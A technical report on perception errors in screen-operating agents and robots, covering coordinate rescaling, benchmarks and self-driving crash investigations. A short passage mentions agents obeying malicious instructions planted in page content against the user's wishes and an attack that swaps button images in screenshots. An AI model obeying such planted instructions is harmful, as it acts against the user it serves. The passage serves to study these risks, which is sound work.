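# Verifying before acting when agents depend on uncertain visual perception

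## How agents see, decide and act

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface a person would use. It takes screenshots as input and outputs mouse clicks and keystrokes. A robot that runs a vision-language-action model works in much the same way, but with camera images and arm movements. Both kinds of system sometimes misread the images they act on. Most of these errors waste only a few seconds, but a few cause damage the agent can't undo, such as deleting a project or spilling water on a laptop. Verification is any step that checks a perception or a planned action against further evidence before the agent relies on it. It takes time, computing power or a person's attention, so an agent cannot verify everything.

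### One turn on a screen

A screen agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, operates the computer for the model. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who connect the company's Claude models to a desktop, describes how the two work together. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with a structured call, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model answers in plain text. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* describe the same loop for their own models. In Google's version, each proposed action also includes a short statement of intent ("Click the search box to type the destination"), which the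 harness can compare with what is under the pointer.

The model does not always get a new screenshot after each action, because it may return several actions at once, such as clicking a search field, typing and then requesting a screenshot. Anthropic calls this a batch and tells developers to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure. An action fails if it does not run, for example because its coordinates are off the screen. A click on the wrong button still counts as a success, so the rest of the batch continues.

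### Why click(450, 320) means nothing by itself

An agent that works through a programming interface might issue a command like "delete project 12", whose effect is clear from the text. The effect of `click(450, 320)` depends on what is at that point on the screen. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that a security rule therefore needs the screenshot, as well as the command's name and arguments, to tell a harmless click from a dangerous one.

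Finding the point on the screen that a model means requires knowing which coordinate system the model uses. Anthropic's models give coordinates in pixels of the screenshot, measured from the top left. Google's use a scale from 0 to 1,000 along each axis whatever the size of the screen, so in a browser window of 1440 by 900 pixels, the pair (450, 320) corresponds to pixel (648, 288).

Suppose a user tells an agent to archive a project, and the menu lists "Delete" one row above "Archive". The screen measures 1512 by 982 pixels. That exceeds the image limit in Anthropic's sample code, so the harness shrinks the screenshot by a factor of about 0.88, to 1330 by 864. The model correctly locates Archive at (450, 320) in the smaller image, which the harness must convert to (511, 364) on the real screen. If a programmer forgot the conversion, the click goes to (450, 320) on the real screen. Measured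 in the screenshot, that is 54 pixels left of the intended point and 38 above it. With menu rows 36 pixels high, the click lands on Delete, and the project is lost even though the model read the screen correctly.

### Grounding, and when a click counts as correct

Grounding turns a description such as "the Archive button" into a location on the screen or an object in the scene. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard formulation for screens, in which the model takes a screenshot *s* and a description *x* and estimates p(*y* | *s*, *x*), the probability that the element lies at location *y*. Most benchmarks use the paper's scoring rule, which counts a click as correct if it falls inside a box that an annotator drew around the target.

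*MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark built on clinical software, applies the rule to whole workflows. If each step is right with probability *p*, an agent completes a task of *T* steps correctly with probability *p*ᵀ. At 95% per step, it completes 20 steps without an error about 36% of the time. The formula doesn't account for corrections, so an agent that notices an error and can undo it will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

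*Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured where the convenient box rule fails. Their probe clicks hundreds of points on a live web page, blocks every request that would change the server, and records what each click would have done. The box did not match the effect of clicking for 17.7% of working targets on a code-hosting site and 31.2% on an online shop, usually because a second element did the same job. For example, a product's picture and its title may both open the product page. Some boxes also contained points where a click did nothing. Yuan and colleagues propose calling a click correct when it has the same outcome as a click on the target.

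For irreversible actions, scoring a click by its outcome seems better than checking only whether it lands inside the target's box. The box rule gives every miss a zero, whether the click lands on blank space or on Delete. *ConClick* (2026) partly addresses this by separately counting clicks that miss the target and land on another element.

### The same turn with a robot arm

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a current vision-language-action model that folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables. Such models run in a loop, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call "observe, infer, execute" in *rMuscle*. The robot collects its camera images, the instruction and its current joint angles. The model uses these to predict a chunk, a short sequence of future movements, which the robot carries out before the next observation. In the *rMuscle* tests, a task typically took 4 to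 40 rounds.

Each movement in the chunk is a short list of numbers. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), each of the robot's actions has seven: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes it. The robot's control system then works out how the joints must move to get the gripper there (*MANGO*, 2026). As with a click, the effect of these numbers depends on the scene, so moving three centimetres forward and closing the gripper may grasp a cup or crush a wasp's nest.

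The model outputs movements in chunks because it is slow. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, one pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint motors need a new target at least 50 times a second. So the model issues half a second to two seconds of movement at a time. While the robot executes part of a chunk, the model takes in no new images. If something bumps the arm, the low-level controllers hold the commanded position, even if the robot should respond differently. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, therefore separate how far ahead a model predicts from how much of the prediction the robot executes before it looks again. The faster conveyor belt in their experiments moved at 5 centimetres a second, so after a full second of movement, an object on it would be 5 centimetres from where the robot last saw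 it.

Suppose a person tells a robot to move a glass that may be full. Grounding the instruction is easy if there is only one glass on the table, but it is hard to see whether the glass is full, because still water in a clear glass changes few pixels. The robot can lift an empty glass quickly and tilt it a little, but doing the same with a full glass could spill water, perhaps onto a nearby laptop.

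### What the agent can observe

An agent using a computer often has evidence besides the screenshot. The browser draws a web page from a tree of elements called the document object model, or DOM. From the DOM it also derives an accessibility tree, which lists buttons, links and fields by role and name so that screen readers can announce them. *Snapshots*, in the manual for the browser-automation tool Playwright, shows a to-do page as a heading, a text box and some checkboxes, each with a reference such as "e10". An agent can then click e10 without specifying coordinates. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* calls references more reliable than coordinates for most web applications, and Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends them wherever the page has a usable tree, partly because a reference still works if the layout shifts.

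Many things on a screen have no useful entry in the tree. Anthropic lists drawing surfaces, embedded video and remote desktops as examples, and for these the agent falls back on pixels. Cheng and colleagues add that desktop and iOS applications often give no access to their structure, and that the text, where it exists, is long and leaves out layout and images. References also expire when the page changes. Even with a valid reference, the agent still has to choose the right element. In Playwright's example, two checkboxes are both named "Toggle Todo", and only the neighbouring text shows which is for the groceries and which is for the flowers. Still, the tree and the screenshot are partly separate sources of information about the same page, so an agent that has both can check one against the other.

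A robot has no tree to consult, so it relies on its sensors. It has ordinary cameras and joint sensors, and may also have depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible point, and touch sensors, which respond to contact. Zhang and Deng write that most current robot models rely on vision, which they think is a mistake. A system can only infer force from the motion it sees, whereas touch measures force directly, along with weight and slip. They cite experiments in which people with anaesthetised fingertips gripped objects far too hard and dropped some of them, even though they could see their hands. They propose that when no camera can show the property that matters, the robot should first lift the object a few millimetres. For the glass, this would reveal its weight before the robot makes a fast movement.

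### Names for what goes wrong

A misclick is a click that lands on something other than the element the agent intended. A misreading is a false belief about what the screen or scene shows, such as a wrong digit, label or object. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. The unscaled click above was a misclick without a misreading. An agent told to archive a project only if it has no open tasks could misread an open-task count of 8 as 0, then click Archive as intended. Checking where the click landed would not reveal the error.

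A stale observation is an image that no longer matches the screen or scene when the agent acts on it. Security researchers call the gap between observing and acting "time of check to time of use". *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the agent as assuming that the screen has not changed since the last observation. Liu and colleagues put the model's thinking time at 200 milliseconds to tens of seconds, which is long enough for the screen to change. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) deals mainly with attackers who exploit the gap, but notes that late-loading content and third-party components routinely change pages without an attacker. Even if a button stays in place, the price next to it may change, so the agent can click the intended button and still make the wrong purchase.

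Stakes are the loss that follows if an action turns out to be wrong. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them takes far more effort or money than the action did. Stakes and irreversibility are separate properties. For example, deleting an empty test project is irreversible but nearly harmless, while changing a setting that takes a busy shop offline is easy to reverse but loses sales until someone does. Confirmation means asking a person to approve a particular action before the agent takes it.

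### Errors that are not errors of perception

An agent can wrongly delete the project even when it sees the screen correctly. It may have planned badly, for example by choosing to delete the project to free some storage. It may have misunderstood an instruction, such as "clear out the old project" when the user meant the archive. Or it may have obeyed a malicious instruction planted in a comment on the project page. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even against the user's wishes, and OpenAI tells developers that only the user's direct instructions count as permission. In all of these cases the agent identified the Delete button correctly, so checking the button again would not prevent the deletion.

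An attacker can also cause a true perception error. Liu and colleagues did this with eight lines of code that swap the images of two buttons in the screenshot before it reaches the model. The model then follows the user's instructions but presses the wrong button. In this case, an independent check of the real screen does help.

It is hard to say how much of the harm agents cause comes from errors in perception. Liu and colleagues recreated 13 scenarios from a safety benchmark, seven of them harmful. By their account, only one of the seven involved a click on the wrong element ("Install Now" where the agent meant "Cancel"). In the other six, the harm came from the request itself or from the agent's choice of file. Seven hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, but they are a reason not to expect too much from better perception alone.

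### Where a check can enter

Before deciding, the agent can gather more evidence. It can zoom in on the menu, read the accessibility tree, or move the robot's camera to see the glass from the side. Because the agent has not acted yet, these checks only cause delay.

The harness can check a proposed action before carrying it out. It can take a fresh screenshot, compare what is at the coordinates with the model's stated target, or ask a person. In Google's loop, the response may include a safety decision that allows the action, requires confirmation or blocks it. Anthropic advises developers who use human confirmation to check before each action in a batch, because one batch can open a menu, choose Delete and press Enter on the "Are you sure?" box before the model receives another image. The harness has more chances to stop a robot, because a movement takes time and can be interrupted between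 chunks or after the first few millimetres of a lift.

After acting, the agent can compare the new image with what it expected. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes assumes a step worked without checking, and suggests explicitly instructing it to evaluate a screenshot after each step. If an agent meant to archive a project but finds it in a trash folder instead, it can restore it. If the deletion was permanent, the check is too late to save that project but can still stop the agent before it reaches the next one on the list.

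## How agents misread screens and miss their targets

### Coordinates lost in rescaling

A click can miss because of how the harness prepared the screenshot. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names oversized screenshots as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. For the Claude 4.6 models, the company's servers silently shrink any image with more than 1568 pixels on its longer edge or more than 1.15 million pixels in total. An ordinary 1920 by 1080 screenshot, at about 2.07 million pixels, exceeds both limits, so the model works from a smaller image than the one the harness sent.

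Clicks can also miss on Apple computers, because a screenshot there often has twice as many pixels in each direction as the screen has coordinates. In a browser window of 1280 by 720, a button at (20, 20) appears at (40, 40) in the screenshot. If the harness doesn't halve the model's coordinates, the click lands 20 too far in each direction and may still hit a large button. A click meant for a button at (900, 500) lands at (1800, 1000), outside the window. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, so a developer who tests only the controls near that corner may not notice it.

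The harness can avoid this by shrinking the screenshot before sending it. Anthropic suggests 1280 by 720 for the 4.6 models, which uses about 80% of the permitted pixels, and 1920 by 1080 for Claude Opus 4.7, which accepts up to 3.75 million pixels. It advises against going below 960 by 540, where small controls lose too much detail, and against changing the image's aspect ratio. It also recommends placing the instruction before the image, so that the model can use it when processing the image. In the company's tests, cutting the screenshot into tiles or overlaying a coordinate grid did not consistently improve results. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose limits may differ.

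### Small and dense targets

Shrinking a screenshot also makes small targets harder to hit. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 display is about 5 pixels wide once the harness has reduced the screenshot to 1280 by 720, so the model has to click within 3 pixels of its centre. An error of 4 pixels in the small image becomes 12 on the real screen, which is 4 pixels past the edge of the box. In a tightly packed toolbar, that may be the next button. Opus 4.7 has a higher limit on image size, so the harness can send the same display at roughly 2576 by 1449, where the checkbox is about 11 pixels wide.

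According to Anthropic, its models click large and medium controls reliably at the recommended sizes but have trouble with checkboxes, system tray icons, dropdown arrows, small toggles and the small buttons that expand a folder tree. A developer can enlarge the page in the browser or have the agent use the keyboard, and a model with a zoom function can inspect part of the screen more closely before clicking.

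More reasoning is a less dependable remedy. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner, which suggests that an agent can plan well and still click inaccurately. The 4.6 models were no more accurate at the highest thinking setting than at the one below it. Anthropic attributes this to most steps in operating an interface being perceptual, so the extra thinking goes unused or leads the model to overthink. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Opus 4.7 scored best at its highest setting.

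### Look-alike controls

Sometimes several controls fit the instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a model told to click Submit on a page with more than one Submit button, and recommends describing the button by colour and position, such as the blue Submit button at the bottom right of the form. This helps a developer who knows the page, but in a longer task the model usually has to work out which button it needs, using the same image it may be misreading.

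Clicking a look-alike of the intended control is more dangerous than narrowly missing the target. A click just short of a checkbox often lands on blank space, so nothing happens and the agent tries again, but a look-alike is a working control that responds to the click. Suppose a settings page lists two projects, "atlas" and "atlas-test", with an identical bin icon at the end of each row. An agent told to delete the test project has to follow its row across the screen to find the right icon. If it slips by one row, it deletes the live project, and the click's position within the icon gives no sign of a mistake.

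### Misread strings

A model can often read a blurred word correctly because few words fit. If one letter of "Archive" is illegible, the model can infer it from the rest of the word. It can't do this with a random string. Even with 99% accuracy per character, it will get all of a 60-character string right only about 55% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Operator, a computer-use agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had severe trouble reading text from the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that when the agent had to copy an API key (a secret string that identifies a program to an online service) or a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. It made mistakes in doing so. In another test, the agent had to find the genome of an Ebola virus in an online archive and report the first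 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters, which OpenAI attributed to misread or miscounted characters. In text editors, its mistakes sometimes compounded until it had spent all its time trying to correct them.

These results are nearly two years old, and models have since become much better at exact reading. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test in which models transcribe printed string quartets. On a scale where 1 means no errors, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a chart-reading test on which Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%. Neither test involves copying keys, but both require precise reading of a dense image, and the best models still make errors on both.

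Better vision would have solved only part of Operator's problem. The string was often available as text, so an agent could have copied it with the clipboard instead of reading it. When an agent does have to read a string, the consequences of an error depend on whether the wrong string would be accepted. A mistyped API key normally fails, but a payment with a wrong digit in the amount still goes through.

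### Hidden content, pop-ups and other disturbances

Some errors come from what the screenshot leaves out. Certain dropdown menus belong to the operating system, not the web page, so a screenshot of the browser's page area does not include them. Anthropic notes that the model then seems to be failing at the task when it cannot see the menu, and advises using the keyboard or the page's underlying code. Windows also cover one another, and a pop-up may open after the screenshot but before the click, so the agent clicks something that was not in the screenshot.

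*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary disturbances like these reduce agents' performance. It uses OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks that agents carry out in a virtual machine, with a program checking the final state. The researchers ran every task under each of nine disturbances, none caused by an attacker, which makes 3,321 tasks in all. Five disturbances change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows. Two imitate an unexpected operation, such as an accidental click or a minimised application. The last two are a network outage and a login check that blocks the agent.

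The best existing agent in the study was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised for operating interfaces. The table gives its success rates and those of an improved version that Sun and colleagues built from it.

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 24.21% | 27.80% |
| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 21.51% |
| Login check | 10.48% | 20.15% |
| Changed resolution | 11.69% | 12.53% |
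| Overlapping windows | 19.25% | 21.17% |
| Minimised application | 20.84% | 24.51% |
| Network down | 22.02% | 23.09% |
| Accidental click | 22.54% | 24.37% |
| Subtitles | 22.75% | 26.45% |
| Stray marks | 23.31% | 27.28% |

The original agent succeeded 24.21% of the time on a clean screen and 18.1% of the time on average across the nine disturbances. Pop-ups, login checks and resolution changes each cut its success rate by more than half, while marks and subtitles made little difference.

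The recorded runs show several faults behind these numbers. The agent clicked on pop-ups even when they left the button it needed fully visible. With several windows open, it sometimes worked in the wrong one. In one run, it was creating a Python file when an accidental click opened the Help menu, and it focused on the menu instead of going back to the file. When a disturbance closed a window, the agent believed its own last action had closed it. At a login check, it kept trying even though it had no way of knowing the password. In these last cases, the agent may have read the screen well enough, but it was wrong about why the screen looked that way.

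Sun and colleagues built the improved version by training the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks on disturbed screens. They also added a second model, the "onlooker", which checks for faults before the task starts and then describes each change on the screen. Success under pop-ups doubled, though some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the 128 training tasks came from the benchmark. Changing the resolution remained almost as harmful as before. This may be partly due to how the program around the model handles coordinates, but that is a guess.

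It is unclear how far these results apply to current frontier agents. The general-purpose models in the study included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which completed fewer than one in ten tasks even on a clean screen, with at most 15 steps allowed. Today's models do far better on the clean tasks and may also be much better at dismissing a pop-up. The success rate also doesn't measure harm, because an agent that closes a pop-up and then runs out of steps scores zero, just like one that accepts whatever the pop-up offers.

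### How accuracy has moved

The most widely quoted test of pointing alone is ScreenSpot-Pro, which pairs high-resolution screenshots of professional software with instructions and expert-marked targets. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* lists 1,581 instructions across 23 applications, five industries and three operating systems. The model has to locate the target in the full screenshot, where a tool icon may take up only a tiny area. Earlier benchmarks mostly used cropped screenshots of consumer applications, which are easier.

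In an earlier ranking of 20 models on that site, the average score was 59.2% and the leader, GPT-5.2, had 86.3%. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 76.9% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (which OpenAI tested in a version with fewer safeguards, called Mythos). These three models worked without tools, which may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.2, since the task is easier for a model that can crop and enlarge the image. At 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra still missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets. OpenAI has since released a successor, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at computer use. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives no ScreenSpot-Pro score.

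OSWorld measures whole tasks, so its scores reflect planning and knowledge of the software as well as pointing. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, R&D World (2026) listed 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5 in June. Models with eight or nine billion parameters scored much lower. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* gives May 2026 scores of 52.3% for GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, 46.1% for EvoCUA-8B and 41.8% for Qwen-3.5-9B. The gap matters even to developers who can afford a frontier model. In one arrangement Anthropic describes, a strong model plans and a cheaper one clicks, so click accuracy depends on the cheaper model.

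OSWorld 2.0 is much harder than the original OSWorld. According to Steel, which keeps a public leaderboard, its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours and require about 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the original. A program checks around 27 intermediate results per task. The usual "partial" score is the share of these results that the agent achieves, and the strict score is the share of tasks with every result correct. On the subset that needs no internet connection, OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Strict scores are far lower. In a run by Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark, Opus 5 had a partial score of 68.3% but a strict score of only 31.4%.

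The newest figures are for a further revision, OSWorld 2.1. On its offline subset, Anthropic lists partial scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 72.6% to 89.3% is not a reliable measure of progress between September and the release of Fable 5.2, because GPT-6 Astra scores about seven points higher on the new version than on the old one. Comparisons within one version are safer and still show rapid improvement. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the same test as Fable 5.2.

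### What a high score per click leaves over

The *MedSPOT* formula for multi-step tasks gives a noticeable risk of a miss even when an agent clicks very accurately. Suppose an agent hits its target 99% of the time, better than any ScreenSpot-Pro score above, and a task takes 50 clicks. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To lower that chance to 5%, the agent would need to hit its target about 99.9% of the time.

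Like the earlier 20-step example, this figure leaves out recovery, which doesn't help anyway when the missed click is irreversible. It also treats all clicks as equally difficult. If 49 of the clicks are on large buttons, which the agent hits 99.9% of the time, and one is on a tiny checkbox, which it hits 60% of the time, the average is still about 99% and the chance of at least one miss is about 43%. But almost all of that risk comes from the checkbox, and its size is a warning even if the model reports equal confidence in every click. Verifying that one click would remove most of the risk. A scaling fault, by contrast, shifts every click at once, so the assumption that misses are independent fails completely.

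Most misses do no harm. If one miss in twenty causes damage, the chance of damage in a 50-click task falls to about 2.5%. Many users would accept that for a single task, but an agent that runs a hundred such tasks has about a 92% chance of causing damage at least once.

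## How robots misperceive scenes

A screenshot is an exact copy of what the computer drew, but a camera only measures light from a scene that wasn't designed to be easy to read, so a robot's errors can start before its model interprets anything. These errors are also harder to correct. A web page mostly stays still while an agent thinks, but a moving car keeps covering ground. Software often has an undo command or a backup, but a robot can't undo breaking a glass. The worst errors injure people, including bystanders who never chose to rely on the robot. However, a robot often has several sensors that measure the same scene in different ways, and when it is unsure it can slow down instead of choosing between acting and doing nothing.

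### Why images of physical scenes mislead

A robot may be unable to see the part of an object it needs to grasp. *Imagine then Verify* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that have to pick up a mug by its handle to pour from it. If clutter covers the handle, a robot with a fixed view grasps the body of the mug and then fails to pour. The grasp may be firm, so checking whether the robot is holding the mug would not reveal the mistake. The researchers therefore count a trial as a success only if the robot lifts the object stably and touches the part that the task requires. Software can guess the shape of the hidden side from other mugs, but several handle positions may fit the visible part equally well, so the researchers have the robot move its camera to find out which is right.

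Robots can misperceive glass and polished metal even when nothing blocks the view. Many depth cameras emit infrared light and calculate distances from the light that returns. Clear glass lets most of that light through, so the camera may measure the distance to the table behind the glass, or no distance at all. A shiny pan can reflect the light away from the camera, or mirror a nearby object so that the pan seems to contain something at a false depth. Colour images are not much better for detecting glass, because most of what they show inside a glass's outline is the background.

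Changes in lighting alter the colours and edges that a model has learned to associate with an object, and a hard shadow can look like an edge. A system with a fixed list of categories has to assign an unfamiliar object to one of them or label it "unknown", and either label may lead to wrong assumptions about how the object will move.

Some properties cannot be seen in an image. A closed carton looks the same full or empty, and a ceramic mug hides its contents from every side except above. A sharper camera would not help with the carton, so the robot has to weigh it, for instance with the small test lift that Zhang and Deng propose.

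### From a few millimetres to a spill

To grasp an object, a robot needs its pose, meaning its position and orientation. Cui and colleagues use the standard formula for turning a pixel into a point in space:

P = T · K⁻¹ [*u*, *v*, 1]ᵀ · D(*u*, *v*)

Here (*u*, *v*) is the pixel and D is the measured depth there. K describes the camera's optics, such as its focal length, and T converts camera coordinates to robot base coordinates. The camera sits on the robot's wrist, so T depends on the measured position of the arm and on a fixed calibration of how the camera is mounted. An error in any of these terms shifts the point P, and nothing in the result indicates that it is wrong.

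Some errors shift an object's computed position much more than others. Suppose the camera is half a metre from a glass and has a focal length of 600 pixels. A sideways error of one pixel moves the computed point by 500/600, or about 0.8 millimetres. A depth error of one centimetre moves it a centimetre along the line of sight. If someone knocks the camera and it turns by one degree, every point at that distance shifts by about 9 millimetres.

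Suppose the glass is 70 millimetres wide and the gripper opens to 80. A centred gripper has 5 millimetres to spare on each side, so a shift of 9 millimetres drives a finger into the glass. A push near the base slides the glass along the table, but a push above a certain height tips it over. That height is roughly the radius of the base divided by the coefficient of friction, or about 9 centimetres for a radius of 35 millimetres and a coefficient of 0.4. A finger that hits a 12-centimetre glass near the rim will therefore knock it over.

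Errors in angle can cause a spill even after a good grasp. If the water is 5 millimetres below the rim of the same glass, it reaches the rim at a tilt of about 8 degrees. A robot that misjudges the angle of the glass by 3 degrees won't spill the water if it moves slowly. But an acceleration of one metre per second squared tilts the water's surface by nearly 6 degrees more, which is enough to spill it. The same error would be harmless with an empty glass, so the damage from a pose error can depend on a property that the camera doesn't show.

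Better hardware can partly compensate for perception errors. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes soft hands that bend to fit an object, which makes the grasp more reliable when the robot has slightly misjudged the object's shape. However, soft hands also make it harder for the robot to estimate how the hand is touching the object.

### Tests with moved cameras and objects

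A vision-language-action model usually turns images into movements without outputting a pose, so researchers can't directly measure the error in its estimate. Instead, they change the scene and count the failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models this way in simulation. It started from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which the best models succeeded about 97% of the time, and varied the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 tasks. *DIVA* (2026), which uses this benchmark, counts 1,599 tasks with a changed camera, 1,142 with changed lighting and 1,525 with a changed layout.

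The table gives success rates for three of the models. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses two cameras, one viewing the whole scene and one on the robot's wrist. The middle column gives results for a version without the wrist camera. π0 is an early model from Physical Intelligence.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
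| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

Moving the camera or the arm reduced success far more than changing the light or the background. The wrist camera helped a great deal, probably because it moves with the gripper and keeps the same close view when the scene camera moves. In a more extreme test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera and left the wrist camera on, and three models succeeded on 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero.

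Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small. They range from turning the camera by two degrees to moving it to twice its original distance or up to 75 degrees around the scene, and a person would notice the largest changes too. The averages in the table include both small and large changes.

Two further experiments suggest that some of the models made little use of visual information about the objects. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target sharply lowered their success, as if they had memorised where it used to be. When the researchers changed the requested object, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success dropped to nearly zero and the robot often went for the original object. A separate check of which object the gripper was approaching could have prevented this, but a clearer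 image would not have.

Training on more varied scenes helps with the kinds of variation it includes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with a changed starting position was still only 30.3%. The training scenes varied in much the same ways as the test scenes, so the gain may not carry over to changes nobody anticipated.

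Newer models do better overall, but unevenly. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% for π0.5. Its predecessor, π0, had scored 53.6%. The paper's own model lost less than two points to changes in lighting, background or noise, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 96.2% with changed starting positions, where most models had failed a year earlier. The same model scored 60.9% with a moved camera, 14.9 points behind the best competitor, and 58.4% with a changed layout. It had scored 98.2% on the original tasks, so a high score on a standard benchmark is still weak evidence of how a robot will perform after its camera moves. All of these results come from simulation and, like the screen benchmarks, they don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones.

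### Tempe, 2018: waiting to be sure

The most detailed records of real-world harm from misperception come from self-driving cars, because the cars log what their software detected and investigators publish their findings. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

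The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was then about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph, so even gentle braking would have stopped it in time. The software did not brake because it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "unknown object" and "vehicle" several times within about a second before briefly classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

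Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the record of where the object had been. Without that record, it usually treated the object as stationary. If a label lasted for a moment, the software treated the object as travelling along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a bicycle would. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, however the software labelled her.

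At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an imminent collision. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such cases, the software waited one second before acting, to verify the hazard, look for another path and give the human operator time to take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

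The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when doing so would soften a crash but not prevent it. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. A simple calculation suggests that it would have hit her at about 17 mph if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the danger. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the impact speed would have been higher than that.

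A car travelling at 43 mph keeps approaching a hazard while its software pauses to verify it. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system prone to false alarms, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking in those cases and made the software keep an object's history when its label changes. It also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

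### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that depended on perception

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked only a quarter of a second before it hit her, at 18.6 mph. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on afterwards as the Cruise car did.

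The car's software was designed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It classified the impact by where it had last tracked the object it hit. The woman was lying on the road, and the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, had only her raised leg in view. The tracked position was wrong, so the software recorded a side impact. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was in the wrong place on its map.

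A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected the legs briefly but did not track them. The car stopped because its wheel sensors showed one rear wheel turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault 5.8 seconds after the impact and ordered an immediate stop.

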